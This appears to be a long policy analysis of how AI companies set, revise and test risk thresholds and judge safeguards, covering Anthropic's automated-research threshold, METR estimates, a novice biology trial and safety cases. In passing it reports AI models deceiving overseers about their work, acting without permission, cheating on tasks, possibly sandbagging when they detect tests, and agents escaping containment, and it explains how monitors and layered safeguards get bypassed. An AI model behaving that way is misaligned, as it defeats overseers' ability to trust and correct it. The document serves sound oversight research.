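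### Anthropic's moving definition of automated research

The companies give amounts only for automated AI research, and even this they have found hard to define. Anthropic added a threshold for it in October 2024 and split the threshold in two in March 2025. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold, which concerned the work of entry-level researchers. It said that ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like.

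Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced both thresholds. One way to meet the new threshold was for AI to "compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the pace of progress or doubling researchers' productivity. In April, version 3.1 specified that it meant the pace of progress. If models normally improve ninefold in a year, for example because computing power and efficiency each triple, doubling the pace means an 81-fold improvement in one year, which would normally take two.

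The choice of measure makes a large difference. METR spent 11 weeks studying how AI speeds up Anthropic's research. Staff who used the company's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. But METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising only 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. Staff may well overrate their productivity, but even if they overrate it by a lot, the two figures would still be far apart.

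In July, version 3.4 addressed a different ambiguity. Progress must now be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without that help. Suppose models used to gain 10 points a year on some scale, would now gain only 6 without AI's help, and actually gain 12. That is double the rate without AI but only 1.2 times the earlier rate, so it doesn't count. Anthropic wants to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, which may never happen if other factors keep slowing progress. It admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

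By then Anthropic was close to the threshold. Claude led none of the company's model research in February and 26% of it by August, under human supervision, according to *Anthropic's Claude starts building its own successor as AI safety debate intensifies* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). The company's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the unredacted version, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026).

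METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read her colleagues' wider study, thought the line for dramatic acceleration had been crossed by November.

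More data might not have settled the matter. METR's estimate of 1.9 has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which includes 2. Applying the policy also requires judging whether automation plausibly explains much of the doubling and whether the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended share prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, it had concluded in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy covers an expected doubling as well as an observed one.

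Including expectations is sensible, because the research behind an acceleration is already finished by the time it shows up in benchmark scores, but it also makes the decision harder to check. Zinner notes that Anthropic doesn't say in the filing which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects from them, and Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing forecasts for future models.

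### Whether a rewritten threshold still binds

Anthropic's July revision made the threshold harder to meet, but the company still declared it met in November. By then, Anthropic had already changed what crossing the threshold would require. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that earlier versions of the policy committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment in February. When Anthropic announced the crossing, it said it was still "evaluating the implications".

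Anthropic justified the change by arguing that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the world could end up less safe. This is a serious argument, and METR had raised the same concern in 2023. But Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. It gave up the commitment because it expected the commitment to become hard to keep, which is when outsiders would most want it to hold.

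Some revisions corrected thresholds that were too strict. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic decided that early signs that a model could copy itself and operate alone didn't justify level 3 safeguards and should instead prompt further testing. If companies could never make such corrections, they would waste effort on the wrong dangers.

Other changes look worse because of their timing. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that its level 3 security had to withstand. Eight days later, it applied level 3 to a released model for the first time, with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic argued that the few employees able to steal a model added little to the risk. Its weapons scenarios involved large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and it thought they were more likely to get one by defeating the model's filters than through theft by an insider.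 This argument may be right, but it would have been more convincing if Anthropic had made it a year earlier.

OpenAI also began rewriting its framework as a model approached the highest threshold. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, cited early evidence that Astra might be Critical and said that OpenAI needed an approach that went beyond its current framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI still judged Astra under the existing framework and found that it had reached the Critical threshold. Because the definition was already public, OpenAI would have found it hard to deny that Astra had crossed the threshold without first publicly changing the definition.

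A stated risk threshold would make it easier to tell whether a company that moves its line is correcting an estimate or accepting more risk. In the fraud example, new data might show that the model attracts 220 attempts a year instead of 300. The company could then move its line from 6% to about 8.2% and still tolerate the same $160 million in added losses. If it moved the line that far without new data, it would be tolerating about $291 million. Anthropic's changelog records its revisions and often gives reasons for them. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta don't publish the level of risk they will tolerate, so when a line moves, readers can't tell whether the company now accepts more risk.

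A company would also find it harder to rewrite a threshold it shared with its rivals. Altman and Brockman want their proposed limits to be part of common safety standards, so that a company taking more precautions doesn't fall behind. The limits could rise as confidence in safety techniques grows. But as InfoCom notes, the proposal leaves open how to enforce the limits and what part governments would play.

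## Testing whether a threshold has been crossed

A threshold is only useful if a company can tell whether a new model has crossed it. For the worst harms, the company can't test this directly, because it can't ask a novice to build a bioweapon with the model's help, so it has to use substitutes. Automated benchmarks are the cheapest, followed by exercises with experts and then trials that compare how people perform with and without the model. Companies can also study how people use a model, but only after deploying it.

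### Cheap tests and expensive ones

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that software can run and score. A company can repeat it on every version of a model, even during training, so it makes a good early warning. Benchmarks are most informative when a model fails. A model that can't answer basic questions about viruses is unlikely to guide a beginner through making one, but a model that answers them well may still be little help in a laboratory. By February 2026, Anthropic's models were passing most of the biology tests that the company could run quickly. Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity" because it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but these tests alone didn't show that the risk was high.

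In expert red-teaming, specialists work with the model on a demanding task related to the threat, and other specialists grade the results. Graders can judge whether a plan is original or workable, which software mostly can't. The method suits Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, which depends on whether a model can replace a world-leading specialist. But a company can recruit only a few such people, and the results depend on the graders' opinions. According to *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, most of Anthropic's case that this earlier model fell short of the threshold came from such exercises.

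In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the model and everything else stays the same, so the difference between the groups is what the model added. That added help is what companies mean when they write "significantly helps" into a threshold. Red-teaming without a comparison group can't separate it from what the experts already knew.

Observing how people use a model shows what they get out of it in ordinary work. OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* (2026) that in October its coding agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

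Models look more capable on benchmarks. METR tracks a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the horizon of public models at up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. OpenAI's agents completed just under half of tasks about a tenth as long. This comparison is rough because the tasks and models differ. But in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam also finds that benchmarks overstate what agents achieve inside OpenAI and Google. He thinks one reason is that benchmark designers favour clear-cut tasks that a machine can mark.

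For a weapons threshold, observing how a model is used may reveal the danger too late, since the first clear evidence could be an attack. Observation works better for automated AI research, where the company is the first user and can study its own staff. METR attributed about 80% of the recent speed-up at Anthropic to the company's use of its own AI, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. Outsiders can't check that figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. It adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

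### A trial with 153 novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners with hands-on biology. They randomly assigned 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

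For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a laboratory in Massachusetts on tasks modelled on building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed their samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a type of virus commonly used to carry genes. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), against five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI group succeeded more often at growing cells (69% against 55%), but this difference fell just short of significance. More of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. In a later analysis, the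 researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

This null result is weaker evidence than it looks because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the actual rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

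By a standard approximation, the 95% interval for AI's effect on the completion rate runs from a fall of about 10 percentage points to a rise of about 7. In GovAI's bioterrorism scenario, AI raised the share of undergraduates who could make a virus by 10 points. A rise that large is unlikely for these models, participants and tasks, but a doubling of the completion rate from 6.6% to 13% is still possible.

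The trial also differed from a real attack in ways that could bias the result in either direction. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and never asked anyone to carry out the whole process. But participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. More skilled users might have got more help, although the people who used the models most were no more successful at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

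### Why the result does not carry over to later models

The models' mistakes were partly what held the novices back. When participants had to assemble DNA, the models often gave them wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. A later model that gets these right could raise the completion rate sharply, even if it were no better at anything else. Hong and colleagues point out that newer tools built for biology already make fewer such errors, and they warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

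The models in the trial were out of date by the time the paper came out in February 2026, almost eight months after the trial began. METR reported in November that time horizons on largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, which would mean more than fourfold growth over that period. Biology skills may not improve as fast, but a company can't assume they won't improve. Anthropic, which supported the trial, gave the outdated models as one reason the evidence on its own models remained ambiguous.

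A company could still get some use out of an old trial by giving the old and new models the same cheap tests on the tasks where the novices got stuck, such as choosing the right DNA fragments. If the new model did no better, the null result would probably apply to it too. The EU's Code similarly allows lighter duties for a model no more dangerous than a safe reference model. If the new model did much better, the company would have to run a new trial or decide without one.

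### Proving a crossing or ruling one out

Mixed evidence often leaves it unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold. The burden of proof a company uses can then matter more than any single test. A company that requires proof of a crossing before it strengthens its safeguards will release the model with the ones it already has, while a company that must first rule out a crossing will add stronger ones.

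*Activating ASL3 protections* explains that Anthropic's policy in 2025 required stronger protections both for a model that had reached a threshold and for one that the company hadn't shown to be sufficiently far below it. Claude Opus 4 therefore got level 3 protections in May 2025, although Anthropic had not determined that it needed them. The model's knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons had improved, and Anthropic could no longer clearly rule out the danger. It had done so for every earlier model, and could still do so for Claude Sonnet 4, which it announced at the same time.

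Anthropic could take this precaution because it had started work on the protections early. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), that work began while its latest model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, still didn't require them. Otherwise, the company would have had to delay Opus 4 or find a reason to call it safe, and ambiguous test results would have made the second option tempting.

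In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automated AI research, though it admitted that the decision was partly subjective. It had noted the same difficulty with the previous model, Opus 4.5. If Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to identify the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them. Requiring a company to rule out a crossing does little to protect people if the company can rely on its own impressions, because it can then nearly always meet the requirement.

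Anthropic had firmer numbers in November, when it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not meet the newer threshold of doubling the pace of AI progress. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the company's estimate that progress was 1.88 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28. When Anthropic repeated the estimate 100 times, 32 of the results were 2 or higher. Most of the results are below 2, so they don't prove that the threshold was crossed, but they don't come close to ruling it out. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic therefore had to treat the threshold as met. Under the policy, the cause of the acceleration also matters, but he is right that the estimate doesn't justify much confidence.

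Requiring companies to rule out a crossing also works poorly once models pass every quick test. Companies then can't rule out much for any of them, so the requirement no longer separates slightly risky models from very dangerous ones. Anthropic found that its uncertainty was enough to justify safeguards on its own models, but was weak grounds for asking other companies or governments to act.

For Mythos 5, Anthropic introduced protections against both known and novel weapons, although it judged that the model had reached only the threshold for known ones. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* concludes from this that companies already make many decisions about models that fall between thresholds. It proposes adding warning levels there, based on which bottlenecks a model removes for an attacker. Companies could then respond in smaller steps, but they would have to check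 for more levels with the same imperfect tests.

### The biology decision on Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic also concluded in November that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the company's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. Part of the evidence came from an exercise in which teams had 16 hours to complete a task with the model's help. The two scenarios concerned bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and rare earths.

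Some results in the passages Mowshowitz quotes look alarming. In the bacteriophage scenario, 13 of the 16 participants said they couldn't have finished in time without the model, as did 14 of 16 in the rare-earth scenario. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days in the assessment of Claude Opus 5.5. The teams' 16 hours is about two working days, so the model apparently made them around seven times faster.

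The quality of the work was less impressive. Graders scored each report's feasibility out of 10, and no report on any model so far had scored above 3. The model cited research that was only loosely relevant and overestimated the originality of small variations on existing work. Anthropic's threshold depends on replacing rare expertise, so it makes sense to weigh these failures more heavily than the time saved. A model can greatly speed up a team's reading and calculations without being able to identify which of its ideas would work.

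Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but not with how Anthropic reached it. He describes the company as collecting data and then deciding by feel, and wants to know what score would have led to the opposite decision. He also doubts that this method would detect a step change in advance. The scores rise a little with each model, and each time the company can reasonably say that little has changed. But someone may find a way around the model's poor judgement, for example by having an expert check its ideas, and the danger could then jump with little sign of it in the scores beforehand.

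The teams also reported problems with the software around the model, which the model may not have caused. Better software could therefore improve their results without any change to the model. Anthropic could answer Mowshowitz's main complaint by publishing, before the next exercise, the feasibility score at which it would treat the threshold as crossed. The score would be partly arbitrary, because nobody has graded a model known to have crossed the threshold, but readers could see whether the company kept to it.

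### Tests that models outgrow

METR's November update is about AI research rather than weapons, but the difficulty it describes is general. Models become too capable for other tests to measure, as they did with the hacking benchmark Cybench. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that METR's estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ranged from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks available. A range that wide does little to show that a model falls below a limit of, say, 20 hours.

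Longer tasks help, but they are expensive to make. For *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR increased the number of tasks lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31, but it measured how long people take on only five of these and estimated the rest. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two specialists attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost over $1 million.

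In the November update, METR added much longer tasks and some that require judgement, which models handle less well. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If poor judgement is what still limits automated research, these are the tasks to watch, but people have to grade them, which takes longer and leaves more room for dispute.

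The highest possible score on a benchmark can also be unknown. Mythos 5.2 solved 341 of the 869 tasks (39%) in ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark, but some of the tasks have no solution. If a third of them were unsolvable, the model would have solved 59% of the solvable tasks.

Contamination raises a model's score when the model has seen the test questions or answers in training and can recall them without working them out. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published software flaws, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Published flaws make realistic test material, but a tester has to exclude any that could appear in the training data before treating the score as a measure of skill.

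### Tests that understate a model

Elicitation is testers' effort to draw out a model's full ability with good instructions, suitable tools and enough attempts. Too little of it makes a model look safer than it is. If a model completes a step of a cyberattack in 20% of attempts, a tester who allows one attempt will probably see it fail. An attacker who allows ten, and can tell when one works, has a 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, chance of succeeding at least once. Before a company cites a model's failure on a test as evidence of safety, it should show that its testers tried about as hard as a determined attacker would.

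Lack of time makes it harder to test whether a model has crossed a threshold. METR tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 and thought it was unlikely to be able to fully automate Anthropic's research, though METR was not certain. METR relied partly on what Anthropic told it about internal results, and Mowshowitz thought some of the evidence was close to anecdotal. The early version was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released, so METR's conclusion is more likely to hold for the released model. But if a company improves a model after the last test, the test's conclusion may no longer hold.

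A model that recognises a test may also perform below its ability, which would hide a dangerous capability, or behave better than it would in ordinary use. Anthropic found that the two versions of Claude 5.2, Fable and Mythos, more often voiced suspicion that they were being tested than any other recent Claude model did, and said this made their real-world behaviour harder to predict. Such suspicion weakens any conclusion that depends on the model treating a test like real work, though it doesn't by itself show that the model is holding back.

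Testers can check the reasoning a model writes out before it answers for signs that it is underperforming on purpose. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes using AI to review the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5. The evaluators concluded that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, but they found many cases of it cheating on tasks, which can make a model look more capable than it is. They also had OpenAI complete a checklist about whether the results could be misleading, and its answers made them more confident. Both checks require the developer's cooperation, and the review of reasoning works only if what the model writes reflects how it reached its answer.

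## Judging whether safeguards are enough

Companies rarely give up on a model because it crosses a capability threshold. If a model poses an unacceptable risk, OpenAI delays it or adds safeguards until the risk falls, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Even the promises to halt development that METR found in company policies apply when a model gains a dangerous capability before the company has protections in place. Once a model crosses a threshold, the company therefore has to estimate the residual risk and decide whether that risk is acceptable.

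OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in late September 2026 because of the model's behaviour, not because of a capability threshold. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with the company's head of safety systems. She said the model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done, and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI hopes to train the same base model further for future versions, so even in this case it was waiting for better safeguards.

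### What safeguards act on

A safeguard can reduce the number of attempts to cause harm, the chance that each succeeds, or the loss when one does. OpenAI lists most of the measures below in its 2025 framework, which distinguishes the risk of malicious users from the risk of a model causing harm by itself.

| What the safeguard reduces | Against malicious users | Against a misaligned model |
|---|---|---|
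| Attempts | Identity checks, early access for trusted customers only, bans | Training the model to follow instructions and avoid harmful actions |
| Chance of success | Refusal training, removing dangerous material from the training data, filters on requests and answers | Isolated test environments, limited internet access and credentials, human approval of risky actions |
| Loss | Monitoring for ongoing misuse, human investigators, limits on how much one account can do | Live monitoring, controls that pause or stop a run |

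Engineers in other industries prefer to design a hazard out of a product. If they can't, they add guards, and they use warnings and instructions as a last resort. Ziosi and colleagues explain that guards can fail and people may ignore instructions. Filtering the training data is the closest AI developers come to designing a hazard out, but it is expensive, and filters make mistakes, especially across many languages. Early evidence suggests filtering can keep complex scientific knowledge out of a model but not simpler tendencies such as toxicity. Developers therefore depend heavily on guards.

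Monitoring limits the loss only if somebody acts in time. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). For likely violations of critical security boundaries, staff then have another 30 minutes to show that the alert is false, and should pause the activity if they can't. The Chinese technology site IT Home reports that OpenAI can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop command, so nearly all the delay comes from noticing a problem and deciding that it is real. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers.

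### How companies test them

To test refusals and filters, companies have experts and automated systems try to obtain dangerous help, and record how much effort it takes. They also pay outsiders who report ways to bypass these safeguards. To test access controls, testers see how many accounts they can open without being detected. For containment, OpenAI suggests testing a model against a deliberately weakened version of the security controls. If the model can't get past those, the full controls are more likely to hold.

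Evaluating a monitor requires measuring both how much of the harmful activity it catches and what share of its alerts are real. Suppose a model has a million conversations a day, 100 of them dangerous. A monitor catches 95 of those but also flags one in every thousand harmless conversations, producing about 1,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alert in ten is real. If reviewers have time for only half the alerts, they will find about 48 dangerous conversations, and a company that reports the 95% catch rate is overstating its protection by a factor of two.

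Developers can also test safeguards on past incidents. OpenAI ran its new monitoring system on the record of the Hugging Face breach, and it raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face (Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*). The result is encouraging, but the test was easier than a new attack would be, because OpenAI built the system after it knew what had happened.

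OpenAI's 2023 framework called for the simpler method of scoring each model's dangerous capabilities again with the safeguards on. In 2025 the company called this approach "flawed", stopped relying on it, and began assessing each safeguard separately. A model that refuses every test question will get a low score for danger, even if a determined user could easily get around its refusals.

### Working out what remains

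In the invented fraud example, the risk model put the added harm at $280 million a year, and the company tolerates $160 million. The safeguards must remove at least:

(280 − 160) ÷ 280 ≈ 43% of the added harm

Suppose they stop 90% of the added harm when they are intact, but fraudsters get past them in 30% of cases. The safeguards then remove 0.9 × 0.7 = 63% of the harm and leave about $104 million, so the company can release the model. If fraudsters get past them more often, the result changes:

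| Cases in which fraudsters get past the safeguards | Added harm removed | Added harm left | Within the $160 million limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 63% | About $104 million | Yes |
| 52% | 43% | About $159 million | Barely |
| 60% | 36% | About $179 million | No |

The calculation works only if the company weights cases by the harm they would cause. The fraudsters who get past safeguards are likely to be more skilled. If they make up 30% of cases but would cause 60% of the harm, the last row applies and the model fails.

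The rate also changes over time. Once someone publishes a way around the safeguards, nearly everyone can use it until the company fixes the flaw. Suppose fraudsters normally succeed in 30% of cases, but succeed every time while such a flaw is open. If flaws are open for a total of just under four months in a year, the average for that year reaches 52%. OpenAI lists the time taken to fix a known flaw among its possible measures of a safeguard, and in this example that time could decide whether the release was acceptable.

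The answer also depends on the $280 million estimate, which is uncertain. At the risk model's high estimate of $880 million, safeguards that remove 63% would leave about $326 million, and the company could tolerate a bypass rate of only about 9%. At the low estimate of $42 million, it would need no safeguards.

Meeting the limit might not be enough either. Feakins, Habli and Morgan explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that Britain's "reasonably practicable" rule lets a company stop reducing a risk only when the cost of going further is grossly disproportionate to the improvement. If an extra filter would cost $5 million a year and remove $40 million of the remaining $104 million in risk, the company should add it even though the model already meets the limit.

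Safeguards can also introduce new risks. Feakins and colleagues give the example of training a model on human feedback, which makes it refuse more harmful requests but can also make it flatter its users. Someone then has to accept that risk or reduce it.

### When layers fail together

Companies rarely depend on a single safeguard. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes four layers of protection. If one fails, the others can prevent the harm, limit it or alert staff. Layers work best when they fail independently.

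Suppose the 30% bypass rate in the fraud example comes from two layers, and fraudsters get past each layer 55% of the time. If the failures are independent, fraudsters get past both about 30% of the time (0.55 × 0.55). But if whatever gets past the first layer always gets past the second, the rate is 55%. About $167 million of added harm would then remain, and the model would fail. The company could have tested both layers accurately and still made the wrong decision by multiplying their bypass rates.

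There are several reasons to expect safeguards to fail together. A skilled attacker is more likely than a clumsy one to get past every layer. If a company uses similar models as filter and monitor, the same wording may get past both. OpenAI expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models, so a flaw in its training methods could weaken both the guard and the model it guards.

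A capable model may itself attack the safeguards. OpenAI's 2025 framework considers models that deceive their overseers, collude with the models monitoring them or plant weaknesses in safety code. If a model showed such an ability or tendency, OpenAI would require a case that the safeguards would still be sufficient. The framework also warns that a model with strong hacking skills could get past isolation and monitoring, which would undermine OpenAI's ability to track all other risks.

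One layer of safeguards can improve while another gets worse. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra behaved better than its predecessor but that its written reasoning was harder to monitor, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. A company can account for this by testing the layers together against the same attackers, which measures their combined failure rate directly.

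### What a safety case adds

A safety case explains why a model is safe enough for a particular use in particular conditions, which a list of safeguards and test scores doesn't do. It sets out a claim, an argument for the claim and the evidence behind the argument. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, and by 2014 about three-quarters of British military aircraft had safety cases in a standard diagram notation, according to Feakins and colleagues.

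A small safety case for the fraud example might look like this:

| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Public access adds at most $160 million a year in fraud losses | The unprotected model would add $280 million, and the safeguards remove 63% of that | The three claims below |
| The unprotected model would add about $280 million | It raises attempts from 200 to 300 a year and the success rate from 5% to 8% | Crime records, expert estimates, a trial with volunteers |
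| Intact safeguards stop 90% of the added harm | They cover every step at which the model helps a fraudster | Tests with requests modelled on real frauds |
| Fraudsters get past the safeguards in at most 30% of cases, weighted by harm | The testers were at least as skilled and persistent as real fraudsters | Red-team results, reports from paid outsiders, repair times |

The argument, in the middle column, is easy to leave out. Red-team results show what the testers managed to do, and they support the 30% figure only if the testers resembled real fraudsters. Feakins and colleagues criticise one published example for AI because it claims that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks and cites evidence, but gives no argument connecting the two. Writing the argument down lets a reviewer challenge it, and here a reviewer might point out that the testers had two weeks while a criminal gang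 has a year.

OpenAI's Safeguards Reports, introduced in April 2025, contain many of the same elements. Each report lists the ways a severe harm could happen, matches them to safeguards, and gives the evidence that those safeguards work, the residual risk and any notable limitations. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, can then recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards insufficient and suggest stronger ones or a narrower release. The framework doesn't require a chain of claims and arguments linking the evidence to the conclusion.

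Anthropic has moved further from checklists. Early versions of its policy attached a list of required controls to each AI Safety Level. In October 2024 the company replaced much of this detail with the results that safeguards should achieve. Version 3.4 calls a list of controls "overly rigid" for future levels of capability and recommends instead that developers make a "strong argument" about the risk. For known biological and chemical weapons, the argument should establish that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether they use the company's products or steal the model.

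Anthropic still promises to keep some specific protections, such as filters at least as robust as its first ones of this type. It also promises to describe in its regular risk reports the risk that remains after its safeguards, and to explain whether the benefits justify it. Weighing benefits makes Anthropic's decision harder to predict from the remaining risk alone, since a large enough benefit could justify a risk that the company would otherwise reject.

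OpenAI took up safety cases later. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability adds complexity that makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines call for written dissents that imagine how the run could go wrong, approval by senior leaders and a list of the remaining risks. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they cover this stage of training but not internal use or release. On 18 November, OpenAI announced that it had introduced safety cases.

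Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, is now checking claims at OpenAI that suggest what such a case might contain. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* lists four: that training didn't reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that strong tests don't provoke subversion, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. The third claim depends heavily on the fourth, because if a model could hide its reasoning, a lack of recorded attempts might only mean that nobody noticed them.

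### Criticism from safety engineering

Feakins and colleagues argue that AI developers use the term "safety case" but leave out much of the method. In established industries, engineers start the safety case when they start the design and update it until they retire the system. The AI safety cases they reviewed mostly justify releasing a finished model by arguing that tests found nothing unacceptable. They point out that an aircraft is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, not because it didn't crash during testing. If AI safety cases leave out the practices that made the method work elsewhere, the method's success in nuclear power is no reason to trust them.

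A safety case can become what engineers call "paper safety", a document that merely confirms a decision the company has already made. The risk is especially high when the company writes the case just before launch, because by then it has spent the money and may have announced the date. OpenAI's September guidelines partly address this problem by starting the case during training, when the company can still change the data, the rewards or the model's internet access.

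Ziosi and colleagues raise a more basic doubt about safety cases, which engineers developed for mature technologies. The method is less useful when risks are numerous, poorly defined or hard to model. A safety case can't rule out a danger that nobody thought of, so it may give false confidence about the rare, severe failures that matter most. Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's guidelines but similarly worries that they rely too much on listing risks. He doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI.

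This objection is stronger against treating a safety case as proof than against writing one. A company that releases a model without a safety case is just as exposed to unknown dangers, and outsiders have less to examine. But a well-organised document can persuade readers of more than its evidence supports, so a good safety case should state what would make its argument fail, as the EU's Code already requires of a Model Report.

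### "Sufficiently" has no number

Under OpenAI's framework, the company may release a highly capable model once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised stronger requirements for what those words mean in practice. The framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but doesn't specify how low the probability of such harm must be. The standard can also change with competitors' releases, because OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group considers the risk from models that other companies have already released. Anthropic's recommended standard depends on the phrase "significantly more likely", which is no more precise.

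Without the $160 million limit, a reader of the fraud example couldn't tell whether safeguards that left $104 million, or even $179 million, were enough. Even a large reduction in risk can't be judged sufficient without a limit. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo that cut the risk of scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, from over 10% to under 1%. If the remaining rate were 0.5% per task, a million tasks would still produce 5,000 cases. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the model could do in each case.

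Developers have reasons for leaving these standards open. Anthropic found that detailed methods went out of date as research advanced, and says it can't yet specify which safeguards future models will need. It also won't guarantee that its protections will always meet its recommended standard, because attackers keep adapting. OpenAI describes its published safeguards as examples, not a definitive checklist, since many of the techniques still need research. Anthropic admits that a drawback of open standards is that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. It thinks outside bodies should eventually decide which arguments are good enough.

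These are good reasons not to choose the safeguards in advance, but a company could still decide in advance how much they must reduce the risk. Engineers who use safety integrity levels for other safety-critical systems first assess the risk, then set how much a protective function must reduce it, and then choose how to achieve that. The 43% in the fraud example is a target of this kind.

Targets for individual safeguards would be easier to check than a target for the overall risk. OpenAI's framework already calls for a way to measure each safeguard and a level of effectiveness it must reach. If the company in the fraud example published a maximum bypass rate of 50% before testing, readers could see that releasing the model at 60% broke the company's own rule, whether or not they trusted the $280 million estimate.

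## Who decides, and by what rule

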